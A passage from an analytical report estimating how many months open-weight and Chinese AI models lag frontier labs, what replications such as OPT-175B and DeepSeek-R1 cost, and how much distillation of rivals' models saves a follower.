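| PortBench (programming) | No | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public programming test and 36 points behind on the private one. The science and mathematics tests can't show much of a gap, because all three models are near the maximum score.

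The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the 9 public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the 8 private ones. Epoch AI also cites weak results on private benchmarks as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

But the private figure may be too high. Private testers often send their questions to an outside company that hosts the open-weight model and promises not to keep the data. These hosts sometimes run the model badly, which lowers its score. Closed models may also have had an advantage on some of the private benchmarks, because OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through the developers' own services. Poor hosting can't explain the PortBench result, though, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce some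 of Z.ai's published scores.

The gap may be larger in real work than on any benchmark. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined measure, yet their firm still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They partly attributed this to Anthropic's better software around the model, so the preference doesn't purely reflect a difference in ability.

### The lag grows on longer tasks

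AISI used two kinds of cyber test. The first consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out 4 months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert.

The second kind is a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. Attacking one of these networks involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not among the best closed models for cyberattacks. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months therefore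 describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Lags can be long on other kinds of task too. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about 7 months behind.

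GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and enough people tested it to show how much the choice of test matters.

| Who compared it | On what | Closest leader | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, its developer | Programming | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
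| CAISI | All skills combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Long tasks for agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The developer's own figure is the shortest. CAISI disputed it because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. The figures at the bottom of the table are more relevant than those at the top for modeling a race to automate long projects, such as AI research.

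### What release dates leave out

All these lags run from one release to another, but a developer can use a model internally before releasing it. The lag between capabilities is

lag between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days, or about 7 months, before OpenAI released it. Chinese developers matched it 14 months after its release, or about 21 months after its training ended. Their lag was shorter than 21 months by however long they held back their own model. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 114 days after that.

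Safety testing delays the leading companies' releases, which could make followers look closer behind than they are. But if those two cases are typical, leaders now hold their models back for less time than they used to. That change would have lengthened the measured lags, so it can't explain why some of them have fallen.

Epoch AI can only score models that have enough public benchmark results, and it notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. In CAISI's test of writing software exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, scored 57 per cent. A lag based only on public models would miss the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

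Followers hold models back too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model because of the risk of cyberattacks. The release date of the weights determines when attackers can download the model, but the date when Z.ai had a working model is a better measure of how far behind it is in a race between developers.

### Lags among the closed laboratories

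The leading companies also follow one another, and race models are often about these companies. Nobody seems to have published a systematic measurement of their lags, but Epoch AI's scores and release dates from May 2026 allow a rough calculation. For each of three models that set a new level, the table shows how many months passed before each rival came within 1 point.

| New level | OpenAI or Google | Anthropic | First open-weight model |
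|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Google: 2 months | 5.4 months | 7.5 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Google: 3.4 months | 3.6 months | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | OpenAI: 0.8 months | 2.6 months | Not within 6 months |

The closed laboratories trailed one another by three weeks to five and a half months, with an average of about three months. The open-weight models took more than twice as long. These lags are longer than Epoch AI's own averages because they count from the day the leader first reached the level. The scores are also quite uncertain (the interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 150.8 to 161.4), so the order of companies that reached the level a few weeks apart could easily be wrong.

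OpenAI must have been working on GPT-5.2 long before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the three-week lag can hardly be the result of copying. OpenAI looks more like the parallel developer in the invented example.

The leading model also now keeps first place for less time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 held first place on the ECI longer than any other model. Cloutier and colleagues found that the leading laboratories released a new model every 213 days on average in GPT-4's time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have released one every 51 days since late 2025.

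### Is the gap closing?

The best evidence that followers are catching up comes from AISI, because it tested old and new models on the same set of narrow tasks. On cyber skills, open-weight models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models, and those from spring 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind. However, the evidence includes only two recent models.

Cloutier and colleagues claim that the time to catch up has halved in each era of AI development, but their figures fall from 8.5 months in the reasoning era to 4.8 or 6 months in the current one, a drop of 44 or 29 per cent. They chose the benchmarks and the starting model for each era after the fact, and each era has only one or two cases. Catch-up time may well be falling, but this evidence doesn't justify projecting further halvings in a model.

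In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, however, the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1, and has grown since. The pattern held on public and private benchmarks separately, which makes an accident less likely. In yaroslavvb's analysis, by contrast, the gap was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, the model before R1. V3 matched a closed model that was almost ten months old. R1 came out less than a month later and was a reasoning model, so it matched much newer ones. The gap will therefore seem to have narrowed if measured from December 2024, but may seem to have widened if measured from January 2025.

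The increase in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The earlier estimate has an interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. It also averaged the gaps only over scores that both kinds of model had reached, which left out gaps that were still open, while the later estimate measured the gap day by day. This change of method alone could account for the extra month.

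Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, prompted the most dramatic claims. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces, in tests by the evaluation company Arena. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lag. By August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

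But UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes, found it significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in CAISI's record of cyber skills since early 2025, Chinese models have improved steadily but always stayed behind the American ones. A follower can thus be level with the leaders on popular public tests but months behind on harder ones, as GLM-5.2 was.

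For 2026, six months is a reasonable central value for the lag of the best open-weight models, with a range of about four to eight months. The evidence is too mixed to justify building a widening or narrowing trend into a race model. AISI also warns that the shorter lag it found does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch AI used different tests from AISI, so its result doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, but it gives no sign that the narrowing has continued.

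## What have replications of landmark AI results cost?

Release dates show how soon a follower caught up, but not what it spent. Replications, in which a team tries to match a result that another team has announced, give better evidence on spending. Academics and open-source groups do some of them, and they are more willing than companies to publish their computing costs.

### Nine attempts

Most of the figures for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, come from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities. Epoch AI compared o1 with DeepSeek's R1, and compared AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, with an academic replica. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) follows the copies of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero,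 which taught itself the board game Go, and AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describe the hardware used for some of these copies, measured in GPUs, the chips that developers most often use for training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the cost of DeepScaleR, a small project that repeated part of R1's training.

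| Original | Replica | Months later | Replica's cost (original's in brackets) | Did it match? | What the developer had disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | 16 at most | Two weeks on 2,000 GPUs | Beat top professionals 20–0, but could not play the original | Method, but not code or weights |
| AlphaGo Zero | KataGo (open-source) | About 16 | 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs | Won over 60% of its games against ELF OpenGo | As above |
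| AlphaZero for chess, December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero (volunteers) | 14 | Months of donated computing (9 hours on DeepMind's hardware) | Level with the best conventional programs | As above |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 | Unknown | Better, though not a close copy | Method and settings, but not weights |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 | $6 million of computing ($49 million) | About 2% less accurate | As above |
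| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI, a research collective) | – | Unknown | No | As above |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold (academics) | 7 | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP (3 × 10²¹) | No, 80.3% against 90.2% on an accuracy score | An outline of the design |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (perhaps 4 × 10²⁵) | Roughly level with a later version of o1 | Very little |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepScaleR | Under 12 | About $4,500 | Repeated only the last stage, on a small model derived from R1 | Method and weights |

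The 7-month lag for Gopher is measured to the date when DeepMind had the model. DeepMind published it a year later, so the lag between publications was 19 months.

Of the two Go replicas, ELF OpenGo used about 670,000 GPU-hours and KataGo used fewer than 14,000, a difference of about 50 times. KataGo's developer achieved most of this reduction by improving the training method, not by learning more of DeepMind's secrets. The cost of the cheapest replica is therefore a poor guide to what a follower would have paid to match the original result promptly.

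Leela Chess Zero shows how a follower can save money by taking longer. Volunteers ran the project's training games on their home computers, so it needed no large computing budget, but training took months instead of hours.

A leader's progress can also make its work easier to copy. Tanksley and Wunsch report that attempts to replicate the original AlphaGo failed, largely because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of games by expert players, which outsiders struggled to obtain. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, and groups soon formed to reproduce it.

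### One replica, four cost ratios

Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that all the computing behind the model, including preliminary experiments and failures, cost $49 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's replica, the corresponding estimates are $1.7 million and $6 million. The imitation cost ratio, c, varies widely depending on which two estimates we divide.

| | Replica's final run ($1.7 million) | Replica's total computing ($6 million) |
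|---|---|---|
| **Original's final run ($12 million)** | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| **Original's total computing ($49 million)** | 0.03 | 0.12 |

Only the ratios of 0.14 and 0.12 compare the same kind of cost for the replica and the original. The 0.03 comes from the accounting error described earlier, dividing the cost of the replica's final run by the original's whole budget, which makes the replica look three and a half times cheaper than it was.

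The ratio of 0.12 is itself uncertain, because the 90 per cent intervals run from $15 million to $130 million for GPT-3's total cost and from $4 million to $10 million for OPT's. Wages matter much less than computing, which Cottier estimates cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project of this kind. Much of the saving came from better chips, which by then were up to six times as efficient. A later section separates this general fall in costs from the savings due to imitation.

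DeepSeek's models have attracted similar comparisons. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put the $5.6 million cost of V3 at a fiftieth of what comparable models had cost, without mentioning that the figure covers only the final training run. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared R1's cost with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training a foundation model had cost "much more" than $100 million. But the $294,000 excludes the cost of V3, the foundation model on which DeepSeek built R1. Including V3's $5.6 million raises R1's cost about twentyfold, from less than 0.3% of OpenAI's to less than 6%.

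### What DeepSeek's figures cover

DeepSeek made R1 in two steps. It first trained V3, a general language model, and then trained it further to reason. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours for the first step and prices them at $2 each, an assumed rental rate for the Nvidia H800 chips DeepSeek used. The cost of the second step became public only in September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The R1 figures in the table assume the same $2 rate.

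| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training to reason | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible, although some people suspected the company of understating its numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of V3's size, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Epoch AI also found no evidence of underreporting in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, and considered the hours rather high for a model of this design.

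The total still leaves out most of what a developer pays for. DeepSeek says its figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. The table also omits salaries and the cost of V2, an earlier model in which DeepSeek tested two of V3's main components. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, whose training can hardly fit into the 5,000 hours listed for final adjustments. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that DeepSeek used other GPUs to prepare a smaller prototype of R1, and cites outside estimates of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars for the whole V3 project.

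### Was R1 ten times cheaper than o1?

OpenAI disclosed little about how it made o1. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* notes that users saw only a brief summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek therefore had to work out its own training method. When it released R1, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* described it as the true replication of o1.

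R1 came close to matching o1 overall, but its results varied by task. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 11 scores for both R1 and the December 2024 version of o1, and o1 was ahead on six. Two of those six come from the same programming contest, and if that contest is counted once, each model leads on five. But o1 led by 17 percentage points on a factual knowledge test and by 8 on a code-editing test, while R1's largest lead was 2.5 points. The two were about level in mathematics and contest programming.

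Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Most of that is a simple calculation. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI added about 0.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the reasoning training. It estimated that this step cost around $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later published, even though Epoch had DeepSeek's description of the method. The total barely changes if the reasoning training was smaller.

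No such description exists for o1. Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o, an earlier general model, and that training in reasoning added relatively little compute. Epoch AI calls the figure speculative. If it is right, R1's final training used a tenth as much compute as o1's.

Most of that tenfold difference probably did not come from copying o1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better and took 30.84 million GPU-hours on more powerful chips. V3 took 2.788 million, about an eleventh as many. Llama was not a reasoning model, so o1's method cannot explain why V3 needed so much less computing time. DeepSeek had a more efficient base model, partly because of its own work on design and training. The next section covers whether it also saved by training on rivals' outputs.

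If o1 itself saved DeepSeek anything, the saving should be mainly in the second step. The final training for this step cost $294,000, but we don't know what DeepSeek spent on experiments or what OpenAI spent on inventing the method. Nobody outside the two companies can therefore compare the cost of imitating the method with the cost of inventing it, which would be the best measure of how much it cost to imitate o1.

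DeepScaleR's $4,500 covers only the second step, on a far smaller scale. Its developers started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, and they had DeepSeek's published method. A follower without a strong base model would have to pay for both steps.

### Most of the money goes on experiments

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, provide the best evidence on how much R&D compute spending falls outside the final run. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their computing costs when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated what the two companies' final runs cost from model size, chip efficiency and rental prices, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column multiplies the first two.

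| Developer | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for training), and models the companies never released. Developers run experiments partly to avoid wasting an expensive final run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says that a developer wants to be sure of its methods before it commits to a long run.

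We can use these shares to correct the accounting error. If someone has divided the cost of a follower's final run by the leader's whole budget, dividing the result by the final run's share of the follower's budget gives the ratio of their total budgets. This multiplies the original ratio by 4.4 for a company like MiniMax and by 8.1 for one like Z.ai.

Comparing final runs with each other is safer, but it can make copying look too expensive if the follower spends relatively little on experiments:

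ratio of totals = ratio of final runs × (leader's final-run share ÷ follower's final-run share)

If R1's final training cost a tenth as much as o1's, final training made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's computing costs, and DeepSeek's share was between those of Z.ai and MiniMax, then the ratio of total costs would be 0.04 to 0.08. Mistakenly comparing R1's final training with o1's total would give 0.01. The $5.87 million for DeepSeek's final training would imply total computing costs of $26 million to $48 million. None of these assumptions is secure, and the ratio still includes savings that came from DeepSeek's own ideas rather than from imitation.

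These shares are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training costs, and without the Hailuo family MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, close to OpenAI's. Z.ai reported only the computing it bought from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. All the figures measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

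Denain and Wu expected followers to have a higher share than the leader, because followers can skip experiments the leader has already done. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, so the data from three companies are inconclusive. The share is also an imperfect measure of what a follower saves. A company that learns enough from a rival to skip half its planned experiments may spend the money on other experiments, which would leave its share unchanged.

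Final runs can also give a misleading picture of how development costs change over time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. A follower that looked only at the final runs would have thought the frontier was getting cheaper to reach. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025.

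### Knowing that it works, and knowing how

Suppose a developer has four ideas, only one of which works. Testing an idea costs 10, and the final run costs 20. A leader that tests them in random order needs 2.5 tests on average and spends 45. A follower that knows which idea worked spends 30, so c is 0.67. A follower that knows only that one of the four works still expects to spend 45, but it can be confident of getting a working model, while the leader risked all four ideas failing.

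OpenAI's closest rivals seem to have lacked that confidence. According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. He guesses that without OpenAI's papers, someone else would have made the same discovery in about six months (90 per cent interval 1 to 18 months).

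The published details saved less. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that control training, and Cottier estimates that disclosing all of them saves a replicator about 8 per cent of its total computing cost. EleutherAI saved about a month by using OpenAI's settings instead of finding its own. It then lost about two months because no suitable training code was publicly available, and another four weeks assembling its own data. The lack of code delayed Meta, which had more staff and money, by only about two weeks.

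Skill can replace some of the money. Cottier thinks that in 2022 only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with $2 million of computing. With $10 million, a team could have made more mistakes and still succeeded, and about four people with a combined two years' experience of training large models might have been enough.

The RoseTTAFold team had less information to work from. Before it finished, DeepMind had described AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, though the estimate depends on how fast the chips actually ran. RoseTTAFold was also clearly less accurate, so this ratio can't be used as a value of c, which requires the replica to match the original's results.

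Developers rarely say how much they spent on ideas that failed. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper about language models that pass text through the same layers several times, is an exception. Its main experiments took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and unreported variants and tests took roughly another 7,000. Anyone who trusts the results could train the model that needed the most compute in about 620 GPU-hours, 6 per cent of the total. That saving of 94 per cent is close to the most a follower could hope for, because the recipe is public and the calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong. The models are also tiny by commercial standards, so a follower at the frontier would probably need more trials of its own.

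### The replications that failed

People hear about replications mostly when they succeed. Cottier found only two teams that had openly set out to replicate GPT-3, and one of them, EleutherAI, failed. Tanksley and Wunsch cite a survey of 1,500 scientists in which more than 70 per cent had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. Few of those failures probably led to a paper that listed their costs.

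Counting only successful replications makes copying look cheaper than it is. If each attempt to replicate GPT-3 cost $6 million and half of them failed, followers would spend $12 million for every success, and c, the follower's cost as a share of GPT-3's $49 million, would rise from 0.12 to 0.24. Leaders' failed attempts should be counted too, because other companies may have tried to build something like GPT-3 first and given up. But a race model that uses only the costs of successful replications should at least include a chance that the follower spends the money and fails.

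Successful replications can go unreported too. DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year, and a company that has matched a rival may never announce it. Such companies are often the imitators with the most money and the most experienced staff, so a capable rival may need less time than the public record suggests. There is also little public information about what these companies spend.

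## How much do distillation and theft save a follower?

A follower that copies a result from papers and hints still has to gather its own training data and train its own model. It can skip some of that work by training on the outputs of the leader's finished model, which is called distillation, or by stealing the model's weights and running them.

### What a rival's model can teach

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Distillation helps most with supervised fine-tuning, because the rival's model can write the worked examples. The best examples include the rival model's step-by-step reasoning, which closed developers try to hide.

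Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that a fine-tuning collection usually has around a million prompts. He thinks such a collection gives the follower only a start. The follower still has to pre-train its own base model, generate and filter more examples, and do extensive reinforcement learning. Finding good prompts is often harder than getting the answers.

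A rival's model could also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The technology writer Ben Thompson argued that this makes distillation more important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and the researcher Florian Brand think distillation has instead become less valuable as reinforcement learning has grown. A large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so using a model like Anthropic's Fable 5 to grade them would be extremely expensive and probably too slow.

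The strongest model may not be the best one to distill from. Lambert and Brand note that the leading open collection of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and that many researchers have failed to build a better collection with stronger models. A leader that restricts access to its newest model may therefore prevent less distillation than it expects.

The follower usually pays for the model's outputs, but this is still leakage because the fee covers only the use of the model, not the help the outputs give a competitor. The fee can also be small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million. The imitation cost ratio, c, should include this fee and the cost of everything the follower still has to build.

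### Large savings on narrow tests

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA). Size here means the number of parameters a model uses at a time.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
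| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME. To reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. A follower that only wanted to pass one such test could therefore save an enormous amount of compute, but c applies only to a follower that matches the whole model.

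Epoch AI has two weaker pieces of evidence about broad ability. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it could have reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, and OpenAI had full access to the teacher models, which an outside customer wouldn't have.

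One of these comparisons is in tokens and the other is in parameters, and training compute is roughly proportional to each. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could make training several times more efficient, but would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

A several-fold saving on final training runs would cut a follower's total budget by much less, because those runs are only part of it. Z.ai and MiniMax spent an estimated 12 to 23 per cent of their research computing budgets on final runs. If distillation reduced the cost of those runs by a factor of five and changed nothing else, the research computing budget would fall by only 10 to 18 per cent. The saving would be larger if a rival's outputs also replaced some of the follower's experiments or training data that it would have had to produce.

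### What Anthropic accused its rivals of

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbade this use. It said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using technical records and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

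Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives much larger figures from a later Anthropic report, which named seven Chinese laboratories. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to five of them.

| Developer | February statement | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
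| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, no figure given |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

An exchange is a request and its answer, and some exchanges may not have become training data. According to Infobae, Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and shown the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic said that Alibaba had also used Claude to help build its training software. These uses may also help a follower, but counting them as training examples would exaggerate how much it distilled.

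None of the three accused companies had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Anthropic knows its own traffic best, but it also competes with these companies and campaigns for restrictions on chip sales to China. In its February statement, it argued that their rapid progress depends in significant part on American models and so does not show that the restrictions have failed.

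### How much was the data worth?

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges reported in February would come to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, since the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens. But he added that researchers often find that a teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem.

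Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. Under the same assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into the Qwen models took about 4 billion, so a campaign of that size might transfer a narrow skill if all the exchanges were good worked examples. But Anthropic said DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers and to rewrite politically sensitive ones, so some of the exchanges weren't. If Anthropic is right about DeepSeek's July campaign, it was about 80 times larger.

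American officials rate distillation far more highly. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls it the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. They also said the campaigns significantly shortened development and reduced its cost, but gave no figure for either.

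Some details of their advisory are hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1, so it could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also said that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Lambert thinks that was too little time for the data to have had much effect.

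The agencies have a stronger case against DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3, which they call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. An estimate of c should add what DeepSeek paid for that data. The cost of producing the same data independently, which could be much larger, matters for the spillover share, β.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on examples from the latest Claude and one on examples from an older open model, keeping everything else the same. Brand calls the result an open question and doubts that anyone will publish it, because a company would have to reveal how it got the data. Lambert guesses that a follower can gain a few months in a specific field where the leader is far ahead. He thinks Chinese developers make progress in mathematics and programming much as American ones do, by building hard tasks and training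 on them.

### Can distillation make up for ten times less compute?

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation made a follower's compute three to five times more effective, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to between two and just over three times. Epoch AI thinks distillation narrows the gap by roughly this much, and that copying the leaders' methods doesn't close the rest. It stresses that it has little evidence for this, and it doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would let a follower catch up.

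Since then, Kimi K3 has nearly matched the leaders on some popular tests, though not on harder ones. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, argues that distillation alone can't easily explain such a narrow gap, and credits the talent and resources that China puts into AI. Lambert and Brand similarly argue that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with open models like Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM by training on their outputs, but nobody has.

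The tenfold figure may also overstate the disadvantage in research. Lambert and Brand point out that Chinese developers have far fewer customers to serve, so they can use a larger share of their chips for training. They also believe these developers have much more compute than they had for their previous models, because of Chinese-made chips and ways around American export controls. A follower with half the leader's research compute would need much less help from distillation than one with a tenth. A modeller who compares total compute and attributes the follower's unexpected success to leakage could therefore set β far too high.

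### Leaders can make distillation harder

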